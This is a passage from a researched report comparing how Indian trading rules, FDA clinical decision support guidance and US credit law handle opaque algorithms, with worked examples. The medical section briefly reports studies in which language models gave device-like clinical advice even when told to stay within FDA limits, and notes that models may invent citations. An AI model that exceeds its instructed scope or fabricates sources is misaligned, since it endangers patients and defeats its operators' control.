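| Both | 2 | 13% |

Of the 15 companies, only Stratzy Fintech, which NSE approved on 24 December 2025, is a pure black-box provider. Under NSE's *Algo Provider* (2026) of 19 January, Modern Algos may offer both black-box and white-box algorithms, as may Stockwiz Technologies under an NSE notice of 2 March. All these approvals are provisional. The 15 companies may not be the whole market, since NSE's full list, updated on 3 November 2026, could include providers approved before or after these notices.

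The rule has not driven black boxes out of the market, since at least three companies have permission to sell them. New providers in the count mostly choose white boxes, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid the analyst's licence. But the count can't show that the licence is the reason, because there is no matching count from before the rule. The share of white boxes may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

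A white-box provider may have published a strategy that it used to keep secret, which is the change that supporters of an opacity trigger would hope for. Or it may always have sold tools that customers use to build their own strategies, in which case the rule didn't make it more open. The notices don't show which is true of each company.

Brokers' own policies also affect the numbers. On a forum run by Zerodha, a large Indian broker, a registered analyst named Mehta asked how to become a black-box provider for the firm. The reply was that Zerodha had no plans to offer black-box strategies, had never been in the business of giving tips and did not intend to start. That stated reason predates the rule. A provider that can't reach a major broker's customers has less reason to seek approval for a black box, whatever the licence costs.

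The count also gives every provider equal weight, whether it has one white-box algorithm and ten customers or 50 black boxes and 100,000 customers. The notices don't describe the algorithms behind the labels, so they would not show whether NSE had accepted a published neural network as a white box under the main text or rejected it under the footnote.

Better evidence would come from comparing what the same companies sold before and after the rule. Researchers could also sample white-box algorithms and check whether customers can reproduce the orders. If many can't, the rule has encouraged providers to relabel their products without disclosing much.

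### The planned AI guidelines

SEBI is also preparing broader guidelines on AI in securities markets. It published a consultation paper in June 2025 but had not issued the final guidelines by late November 2026. The news agency IANS reported in August 2026 that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said regulated firms would remain responsible for the AI tools they use (*AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools*).

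In October, Pandey said SEBI was finalising a tiered framework with accountability standards, data controls, kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). SEBI was also considering a sandbox in which firms could test new AI tools under controlled conditions. IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reports that in mid-November Pandey said the guidelines would come soon and would include mandatory disclosures and a "human-in-the-loop" for critical decisions. On 21 November, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still described them as in preparation.

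Pandey has not said publicly what will decide an AI system's tier. SEBI could use the size of the possible loss, the number of customers or how hard the model is to understand. If complexity counts, the guidelines could cover the published neural network that the trading circular may not cover.

The guidelines' effect will also depend on which firms they bind. SEBI regulates brokers and registered analysts, so it could hold them directly responsible for their AI tools. It doesn't regulate white-box providers, so it would have to act through their brokers. Unless the final text changes this, a company that publishes a neural network no one can interpret could face less direct supervision than one that hides a two-line moving-average rule.

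## United States medical software: when a clinician can review the advice

American law also puts some medical software in a stricter category because its users can't check it, but here the clinician who uses the software holds the license, not the company that sells it. If the clinician can review the basis for the advice, Congress exempts the software and leaves the decision to the clinician's judgment. Otherwise the software is a medical device, and its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

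Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA published a final interpretation in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding, so developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

### Four conditions for the exemption

Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions in the statute. The examples in the table come from the FDA's guidance.

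| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal | Reads a radiologist's written report | Measures a nodule on the scan |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Matches a diagnosis to practice guidelines | Draws on sources that nobody can verify |
| It supports a health care professional or gives them recommendations | Ranks arthritis treatments for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
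| It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, and not rely primarily on it | Shows which guideline criteria the patient meets | Suggests follow-up tests without saying what information it used |

The condition on independent review makes opacity a reason to regulate software as a medical device, as two of the FDA's examples show. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It is exempt from device regulation because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. Another program ranks depression treatments in the same way, but it is a device solely because it doesn't give the doctor the full reports or identify the closest studies.

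The software must not be opaque to its intended professional user, but the patient doesn't have to understand it. The FDA's definition of a professional covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, including pharmacists and clinical social workers. An oncologist might be able to assess the studies behind a chemotherapy ranking when a practical nurse could not, so the same program could be exempt if it is intended for oncologists but count as a device if it is intended for practical nurses.

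The statute also makes the exemption depend on potential harm. Software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device can't use the exemption. After giving notice and taking comments, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can also withdraw the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Software that is a device however transparent it is

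Software that analyses medical images is always outside the exemption. A program that measures the width of a nodule with a formula anyone could check is a device, just like a neural network that looks for cancer in the same scan. Once a radiologist has written the measurement in a report, using that figure does not by itself make other software a device.

The same rule applies to signals and patterns, and the FDA defines a pattern as repeated measurements from a system that acquires signals. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. It treats five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, but lets exempt software use the average number of steps a patient with lung disease walks each day.

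Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, although under separate policies the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Congress could not rely on patients being licensed, as it could with clinicians, so even a simple points table can be a device when a company turns it into an app for patients.

These limits make the effect of the opacity trigger fairly narrow. Developers of image software have the most accuracy to gain from opaque models, but they face the device rules whichever kind of model they choose. The trigger affects software that works from records, laboratory results and written text, and developers lack good interpretable models only for written text.

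### What the FDA wants clinicians to know

To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers disclose five kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- **Purpose:** what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what medical information it needs, why that information is relevant, how to obtain it and how good it has to be.
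- **Method:** a plain-language summary of the general approach, such as expert opinion, statistical modelling or machine learning.
- **Data and validation:** whose records the developer used, whether it tested the software on separate data, and what the clinical studies found, including groups for which performance is poor or unknown.
- **The individual patient:** the relevant facts about this patient, along with anything missing or unexpected in the record.

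In the FDA's lung disease example, the software suggests follow-up options, such as an office visit or a chest scan, based on the patient's age and daily steps. It displays the patient's average over time next to figures for people of similar age and disease severity, and warns the doctor if several days of step data are missing. The doctor might know that the patient was away from home without the step counter that week, and ignore the suggestion.

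The FDA requires much less than India's replication test, because a doctor doesn't need to be able to recalculate a recommendation. The FDA asks for adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". A developer could probably keep its exact formula secret and still qualify, as long as it described the inputs, data, studies and main reasons well enough.

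The FDA also warns against giving clinicians too much information. It wants the most useful facts first, with further detail available on request, and says developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their presentation works. But it sets no minimum accuracy under the review condition. Software with mediocre results could meet the condition if the developer described those results honestly, whereas the maker of a device may have to show the agency that the product is safe and effective.

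### The mammogram example

The guidance describes a program that fails the review condition even though its developer has disclosed a lot about it. After a patient's annual mammogram, the program reads the medical record, including the latest mammography findings, and lists follow-up options for the clinician to consider. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance. The labelling identifies its purpose, intended users and patients. The decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence.

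The FDA nevertheless classes this program as a device because three pieces of information are missing. The additions in the table are examples of what a developer could supply.

| What the clinician can't tell | What the developer could add | Would the model have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Which information the program takes from the record and the radiologist's report | A list of inputs, such as age, breast density, earlier biopsies and family history, with a warning when one is missing | No |
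| Whether the development and validation data were independent, and how cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups | A breakdown of both datasets, and a statement of whether any patients appear in both | No, but the developer may need to run a new test if the datasets overlap |
| Which key variables influenced the recommendation | A line beside each recommendation, such as "very dense tissue; mother diagnosed at 42" | Probably not |

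The first two additions would be useful whatever kind of model the program contains. If 80,000 of the 100,000 cases came from two hospitals with mostly white patients, a clinic with mostly Black patients would have good reason to be cautious. A developer that bought the model from another company might not have these figures, but it could get them without simplifying the model.

The line about key variables comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. A points table would show those variables directly, but a developer with 500 boosted trees could keep that model and generate the line with a post-hoc method such as LIME. The FDA presumably wants the variables that actually influenced the recommendation, but the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should demonstrate this, and a clinician can't tell from the line whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The easiest way to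 fix the example is therefore to add documentation and an explanation tool to the existing model.

In the FDA's other examples, every program that fails the review condition does so either because the decision is urgent or because the developer hasn't provided enough information. None fails because its model is too complex for a person to follow. Elsewhere, the FDA lists a very similar breast-screening program as exempt, provided it meets the review condition. That program uses a patient's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 gene status to recommend that a clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound.

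A developer would have to change a model that relied on inputs that clinicians don't understand or that medicine doesn't yet accept. The FDA wants the relevance of patient information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed research. Suppose a model found that an obscure combination of blood results predicted breast cancer, for reasons nobody knew. The developer might have to remove the combination from the model, or publish enough evidence for doctors to accept it. The developer might not have to explain why the combination predicts cancer, because the FDA asks for scientific support and its guidance doesn't mention a known biological mechanism.

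### What changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA put significant weight on the plural word "recommendations" in the statute and treated a specific output as a reason to class software as a device, according to the law firm Covington. Developers seemed to need to offer a list of options for every case, even when a competent doctor would consider only one.

The FDA still reads the statute this way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, so its developer depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. Covington points out that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

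| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **A single recommendation** | Device | Device in law, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| **An urgent decision** | Fails the condition on supporting a professional | Fails the review condition |
| **Information for clinicians** | Detailed recommendations | Largely the same recommendations, with more emphasis on usability |
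| **Advice for patients** | Device | Device |

The change on urgent decisions has little practical effect, because the software still counts as a device, though for a different reason. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency now matters only when the agency considers whether a clinician can review the advice. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse when people are in a hurry.

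In one example, a program predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a focus of FDA oversight, and Faruq and Deoras give the review condition as the only reason. The model could be equally simple in both cases, but the clinician has less time to think about the 24-hour prediction.

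The FDA treats a program's advice as unreviewable when the decision is urgent, even if the model is readable. This makes sense if opacity depends on what a particular person can follow at a particular time, but it removes one advantage of a readable model. A doctor might be able to check a four-item points table in ten seconds, while checking 500 decision trees would take far longer than any emergency allows. The FDA also counts as urgent a program that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure, although a doctor might sometimes have hours to consider the warning. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't explained where urgency begins.

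Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes them as more than minor and finds it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment first. On opacity, Cooley's description fits better, because the FDA kept the review condition and most of its recommended disclosures.

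### A language model that cites guidelines

The guidance hardly mentions AI, and it doesn't say how a language model for clinicians could qualify for the exemption. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that reads a kidney patient's notes and suggests three treatments. For each one, it cites a practice guideline and writes a paragraph matching the patient's laboratory results to the guideline's criteria.

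On screen, the assistant's output looks almost the same as that of a kidney program that the FDA lists as meeting the review condition. Both list treatments for a clinician, name the guidelines and explain how the patient fits them. The assistant would be a device if it also analysed a scan. If it only reads notes, its status depends mainly on what the "basis" of a recommendation means.

The basis for the advice could mean the medical evidence behind it. A doctor could then open the guideline, compare it with the patient's record and decide whether the recommendation is sound. The doctor would not need to know how the language model found the passage, just as they would not need to know how a colleague remembered it.

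The basis for the advice could also be the process that led the model to give it. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that the real basis is a sequence of probabilities for each piece of text, which no clinician can usefully inspect, and that a written rationale is just more output from the same model. If so, no current language model could meet the condition, however good its citations.

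The FDA's wording supports both readings. The agency asks for background on "underlying sources", which suggests medical evidence. But it also faults the mammogram program for not showing which variables influenced its advice, which concerns the process. The evidence reading seems more workable, since the FDA says developers can meet the condition regardless of complexity. Even on that reading, a language model has several problems that the kidney program doesn't.

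*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* warns that a model may invent a source, or cite a real one that doesn't support the claim. Doctors can catch both errors by opening every source, but at two minutes per citation, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, with three citations each, would spend two hours a day checking. Checking citations also won't reveal a treatment the model should have suggested but left out.

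The developer may also struggle to describe the data and validation. It may not know what text another company used to train the underlying model. A test of kidney recommendations wouldn't show how well the assistant answers questions about epilepsy, and the same question may get a different answer the next day.

A narrow assistant could deal with many of these problems by drawing only on a fixed library of guidelines, showing the exact passage behind each recommendation, listing the other treatments in the guideline and publishing test results for kidney patients. On the evidence reading, it would have a reasonable claim to the exemption, much stronger than that of a general assistant that answers any medical question. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) reports that Prof Valmed, a narrow tool that uses a language model to search a curated collection of guidelines and published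 research, in 2025 became the first language model certified as a medical device in Europe.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA has started work on rules for generative AI devices, but it hasn't settled which language models count as devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no change in policy and leaves that question open, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

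The FDA's discussion paper would grade the risk of software that is already a device by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the amount of evidence required would depend on these two factors, not on whether the product contains a language model. A suggestion to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make the chest-pain advice less directive. Opacity would matter only indirectly. For instance, advice to patients could rank higher because patients can't check it.

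The FDA would also test these devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors. Developers would run benchmarks of knowledge and safety, then confirm the results in more realistic clinical settings. This is close to what opponents of opacity triggers want. It would also apply the logic of professional licensing to software, without anyone having to follow the software's reasoning. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

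Clinicians and businesses want different things from the eventual rules. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how safely generative AI devices perform. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate these tools. If they are right, it is harder to justify exempting a language model on the grounds that a clinician can review its advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to keep software that falls outside the statutory definition out of the new framework. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in early November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments.

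Accounts differ on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive for a September 2026 report that the FDA had not, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. Innolitics says that the FDA cleared a narrow language-model function made by the company UpDoc in December 2025. Both may be right if the department doesn't count UpDoc's product as a generative AI device, since Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

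### Device-like advice from unregulated models

General-purpose models already give advice that would make a dedicated product a medical device. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested two popular language models without FDA authorisation on a range of clinical scenarios, and both readily gave device-like advice. The team's 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, reports that the models did so even when the researchers told them to stay within the FDA's guidance.

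Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that AI models instructed to stay within the exemption still went outside it, most often in simulated emergencies. The FDA thinks clinicians can't review advice in those situations. The study shows that a developer couldn't keep those models within the exemption through instructions alone. However, companies have since replaced the models, and the study didn't measure whether the advice harmed anyone.

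Giving medical advice doesn't by itself make a chatbot a medical device, because the legal definition depends on the product's intended use. Penn LDI says that language models would probably meet the definition if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, already meets it because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care. MedTech Dive reports, however, that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's oversight.

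As a result, the people least able to check medical advice may get it from the least regulated products. Chatbots have also become less likely to include a disclaimer. EMARKETER describes a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical queries carried one in 2022, compared with 1% in 2025.

*Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (2026) cites American Medical Association figures showing that 81% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Those figures include scheduling and note-taking, so they don't show how many physicians ask a language model for a diagnosis.

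Moving more of these products into the device category would bring them under FDA regulation, but would not necessarily produce good clinical evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an earlier review of 903 devices, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study. The category offers other protections, such as recalls, but these figures weaken the argument that the FDA's review makes up for a clinician's inability to check the advice.

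### Staying outside the device rules

Some companies seem to design generative AI products to avoid device status. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies concentrate on administrative work or on following up on established guidelines while they wait for the FDA to clarify its requirements. This is one lawyer's impression, not a count of products, but her work gives her some view of what companies choose to build.

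The 2022 rule on single recommendations gave developers a reason to add treatments that no sensible doctor would choose, in the hope of avoiding device status. This would change the display but not the model. Covington describes the pressure to do this but does not name a company that did.

Neither response makes a model easier to follow. A company that limits its assistant to scheduling and paperwork reduces the harm a wrong answer can do, but the underlying language model is just as opaque.

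## United States credit: the same duty to give reasons for every model

American credit law has no stricter category for opaque models. Every lender that refuses a loan owes the applicant specific reasons, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. How hard this duty is to meet with an opaque model depends on what counts as a reason.

### What a refusal notice must contain

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women and later extended to race, age and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and its official comments. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or cuts one customer's credit limit must send an adverse action notice, which either states the reasons or tells the customer how to get them. In a circular on complex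 models, the CFPB (2024) explained that these notices help to prevent and expose discrimination, and that they let people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

Under a passage of Regulation B that the compliance forum BankersOnline reprints, the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or cite its "internal standards or policies". The official comments, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, add more rules. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice has to mention it. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's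 stage.

The comments also set no fixed number of reasons and suggest that more than four probably won't help. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short. Bibal and colleagues rank explanation duties on four levels, and this one is close to the lowest, which requires only the main features behind a decision.

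### One refusal under a points table

The invented three-factor scorecard described earlier approves anyone with 60 points. The applicant with three years in the job, one missed payment and half the credit limit in use got 15 points for each, or 45 in total, so the lender refused the loan and now has to pick the principal reasons for the refusal.

The official comments accept two methods for choosing which factors to name. The lender can name those on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among people who only just passed, or furthest below the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method.

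Only one combination of scores on this scorecard adds up to 60 points, so everyone with that total has the same three scores. The table's averages for all applicants are invented.

| Factor | Refused applicant | People with exactly 60 points | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 15 | 32 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 30 | 20 |
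| Total | 45 | 60 | 62 |

Under the first method, the notice would give one reason, the share of the credit limit in use. Under the second, missed payments would come first, because the applicant is 17 points short on those and only 5 on credit use. Both notices are true and comply with the rules. The applicant could gain the missing 15 points by getting credit use below 30%, or gain 25 by going a year without a missed payment.

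Even the first method leaves the lender some choice, because it covers people "at or slightly above" the pass mark. The next possible score on this card is 70. If the lender includes people who scored 70, and most of them have no missed payments, missed payments could become the main reason under this method too.

The choice of comparison therefore matters even for a model anyone can follow. But the scorecard limits which reasons the lender can give. The applicant already has the maximum points for time in the job, so no comparison could make that a reason for refusal. Anyone with a copy of the scorecard can check this.

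### The same refusal when the factors interact

Suppose a competing lender trains a model on the same three facts. The model also scores this applicant at 45, and the lender also approves at 60, but the effect of each fact depends on the others. In the training data, people who missed a payment soon after changing jobs might usually have caught up, while those who missed one in a steady job were often in more serious financial trouble. More time in the job would then raise the score of applicants with a clean record and lower it for those with a missed payment.

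The table compares the refused applicant with four people whom this model would approve.

| Person | Time in job | Missed payments | Credit limit in use | Score | What the comparison suggests as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 3 years | One | 50% | 45 | |
| Ana | 1 year | One | 50% | 60 | Time in current job |
| Ben | 3 years | None | 50% | 80 | Missed payments |
| Carla | 3 years | One | 20% | 70 | Share of credit limit in use |
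| Dev | 1 year | None | 50% | 65 | Depends on the order of the changes |

Ana, Ben and Carla each differ from the refused applicant in one respect, and each comparison gives a different reason for the refusal. The model used all three facts, so a lender could say that any of them was "actually scored". But the lender can't tell from the model which one was the principal reason.

Dev differs from the refused applicant in two respects, his job and his lack of a missed payment, and his score is 20 points higher. Changing the applicant's job first raises the score from 45 to 60, and then removing the missed payment raises it to 65. In this order, the job lowered the applicant's score by 15 points and the missed payment lowered it by 5. Removing the missed payment first raises the score from 45 to 80, and then changing the job lowers it to 65. In that order, the missed payment lowered the score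 by 35 points and the applicant's job raised it by 15.

One common solution, the Shapley value from game theory, takes the average over every order. Here it gives

- time in job: (15 − 15) / 2 = 0
- missed payments: (5 + 35) / 2 = 20.

These add up to the 20-point difference, which is useful, and the widely used explanation tool SHAP is based on this calculation. But the average doesn't show that time in the job mattered a great deal for this applicant. If the lender had used Ana for comparison instead, the same calculation would have attributed the whole refusal to time in the job.

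The first official method compares the applicant with people like Ana, who only just passed. The lender might then send a notice that says "time in current job". Most people would read that as "too short" and stay in the job, although the model marked this applicant down for having been there too long. The lender doesn't have to correct this misreading, because it doesn't have to say how a factor counted. The lender could avoid the problem by building a model in which each factor can push the score in only one direction.

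The official methods also depend on each factor having its own score, as on a points table. A model whose factors interact has no such scores until the lender adds a method that creates them. This leaves nothing definite to compare a tool's results with, so it is hard to say whether they are "substantially similar" to those of the official methods.

### Tests of explanation tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022, tested how well such tools work. It was written by FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology, and a Stanford team that included Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, two of the economists behind the study of targeted audits. The researchers applied tools from seven companies, as well as free ones such as SHAP and LIME, to models that predicted credit card default. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees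 and neural networks.

For the part on adverse action notices, the researchers used each tool to identify the features behind individual refusals. They then checked whether those features had affected the refusal. For example, they tested whether changing the identified features lowered the predicted risk more than changing randomly chosen features did.

Some tools passed such checks even on complex models, so a lender with an inscrutable model can do much better than guess. But no tool was best at everything, and results depended on how people set up and used them. Different tools could also name different features for the same refusal. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since a credit file may contain several closely related measures of missed payments. Some may come from the problem in the worked example, where different comparisons give different answers and none is simply wrong.

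This is fairly good evidence that lenders can produce relevant reasons for complex models, but weaker evidence about the notices people receive. The companies knew researchers were testing their tools, while an ordinary lender may install such a tool and never check it. Some features, such as "time in current job", also pass the test but tell the applicant little.

### Sound scoring and "judgmental" systems

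Regulation B divides credit systems into two categories by whether the lender has tested them, regardless of whether anyone can understand how they work. The first category covers systems that evaluate applicants mechanically and are "demonstrably and statistically sound", a definition that the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) repeats in the Federal Reserve's parallel rule. To qualify, a system must be based on data about good and bad borrowers from a reasonably recent period. The lender must also develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. All other systems are classed as "judgmental".

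The distinction matters only for age. According to a separate answer on BankersOnline, a lender may use an automated system that fails the test, but Regulation B then treats the system as judgmental, as if a loan officer had made the decision.

| System | Can a person follow it? | Category | Can it score age directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table, fitted to repayment data and revalidated | Yes | Sound | Yes |
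| Boosted trees, fitted to the same data and revalidated | No | Sound | Yes |
| Points table that a manager wrote from experience | Yes | Judgmental | No |
| Loan officer | Only in part | Judgmental | No |

An opacity trigger would reverse the results in the second and third rows. The lender has more freedom with the boosted trees than with the manager's table because it has evidence that the trees predict repayment.

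That freedom is limited, because under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a statistically sound scoring system must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. If a points table gives 10 points to people in their twenties and 25 to people in their forties and fifties, it must give at least 25 to someone aged 70. A lender using a judgmental system can consider age only as part of another question about the applicant, such as whether someone about to retire will have enough income to repay a long loan.

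Anyone can check the points table against this rule in seconds. Boosted trees have no line for age, because the effect of age may depend on everything else in the file. The lender could instead audit that one variable by rerunning each older applicant's file with younger ages and checking whether the score ever rises.

This part of Regulation B shows that a legislature can define a category by statistical evidence, as opponents of opacity triggers recommend. It doesn't show that such a category protects people well, because lenders validate their own systems, the definition sets no minimum accuracy, and a lender that doesn't want to score age is no worse off in the other category.

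### Two circulars and their withdrawal

As lenders began using machine learning, the CFPB issued two circulars on what the notice duty meant for complex models. In the first, Circular 2022-03, the bureau told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) quotes the bureau's warning that lenders can't excuse a violation by saying their technology is "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new".

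On this reading, the notice duty could rule out some opaque models. But the lender has to explain individual refusals, not the whole model. A post-hoc method might be enough if its reasons are accurate.

The CFPB's Circular 2023-03 dealt with vague reasons. The bureau publishes sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders might tick whichever box comes closest. In one of the bureau's examples, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, and the lender gives the reason as "insufficient projected income". That reason would probably break the law, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it implies about future income. In another example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

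The bureau withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, which appear on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Acting director Russell Vought gave general reasons in the notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting enforcement back to what statutes require. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

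The notice did not criticise either circular's guidance on credit models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that advises consumers' lawyers, points out that the statute, Regulation B and the official comments stayed the same. NCLC (2025) argues that courts can still adopt the reasoning in withdrawn guidance if they find it persuasive. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but the circulars never bound lenders, and much of their content restated rules that remain in force.

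| Rule or interpretation | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and be the principal ones | Statute and Regulation B | In force |
| Reasons must describe the factors actually scored, however odd | Official comments | In force |
| Ticking the closest box on the sample form is not enough | Appendix C of Regulation B | In force |
| A lender may not use a model if it can't then give accurate reasons | 2022 circular | Withdrawn, but arguably follows from the rules above |
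| "Insufficient projected income" won't do if the real reason was the applicant's profession | 2023 circular | Withdrawn, but a court could still agree |

The larger change is probably in enforcement, because the agency best placed to inspect lenders' models and files across the industry has said it will do less of this. State attorneys general and bank supervisors can also enforce federal consumer law, and refused applicants can sue under the Act. But an applicant given a plausible but inaccurate reason has little cause to suspect it, and finding such errors usually requires inspecting the lender's model and files.

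### The end of disparate-impact liability

In 2026, the CFPB also removed the disparate impact test, or "effects test", from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the law without meaning to if a neutral-looking practice harmed one group of applicants more than others. The lender could defend the practice if it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

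Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, and one approves 60% of Black applicants while the other approves 68%. Using the first could have been unlawful under the old test, because the second is just as accurate and turns down fewer Black applicants. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data, so such alternatives may be common.

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that, according to the bureau's *Regulations and policy* page, deleted the effects test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. The new official comment still covers neutral criteria that stand in for race or another protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention" of helping or harming people on that basis.

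This wording leaves a gap for machine learning. A model with hundreds of variables can reconstruct much of the information in an applicant's race without anyone designing it to or noticing. The CFPB's comment doesn't cover this if nobody intended it. Intent will be harder to prove the less a lender knows about what its model has learned.

The bureau mainly argued that the old test had no basis in the statute's wording. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that regulators and courts had read the statute as supporting the test for 50 years, and that Congress amended the statute several times in that period without objecting. The group also notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws.

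Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The first began in Washington in May 2026. The plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include SolasAI, one of the seven companies whose tools FinRegLab tested. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC represents both plaintiffs.

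The rule did not change adverse action notices, but notices can't replace the effects test. A Black applicant whom the first model refuses might get an accurate notice about credit use, but it wouldn't show that the lender had an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law also gives people a right to reasons for automated credit decisions, and in some respects it requires more than US law does. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

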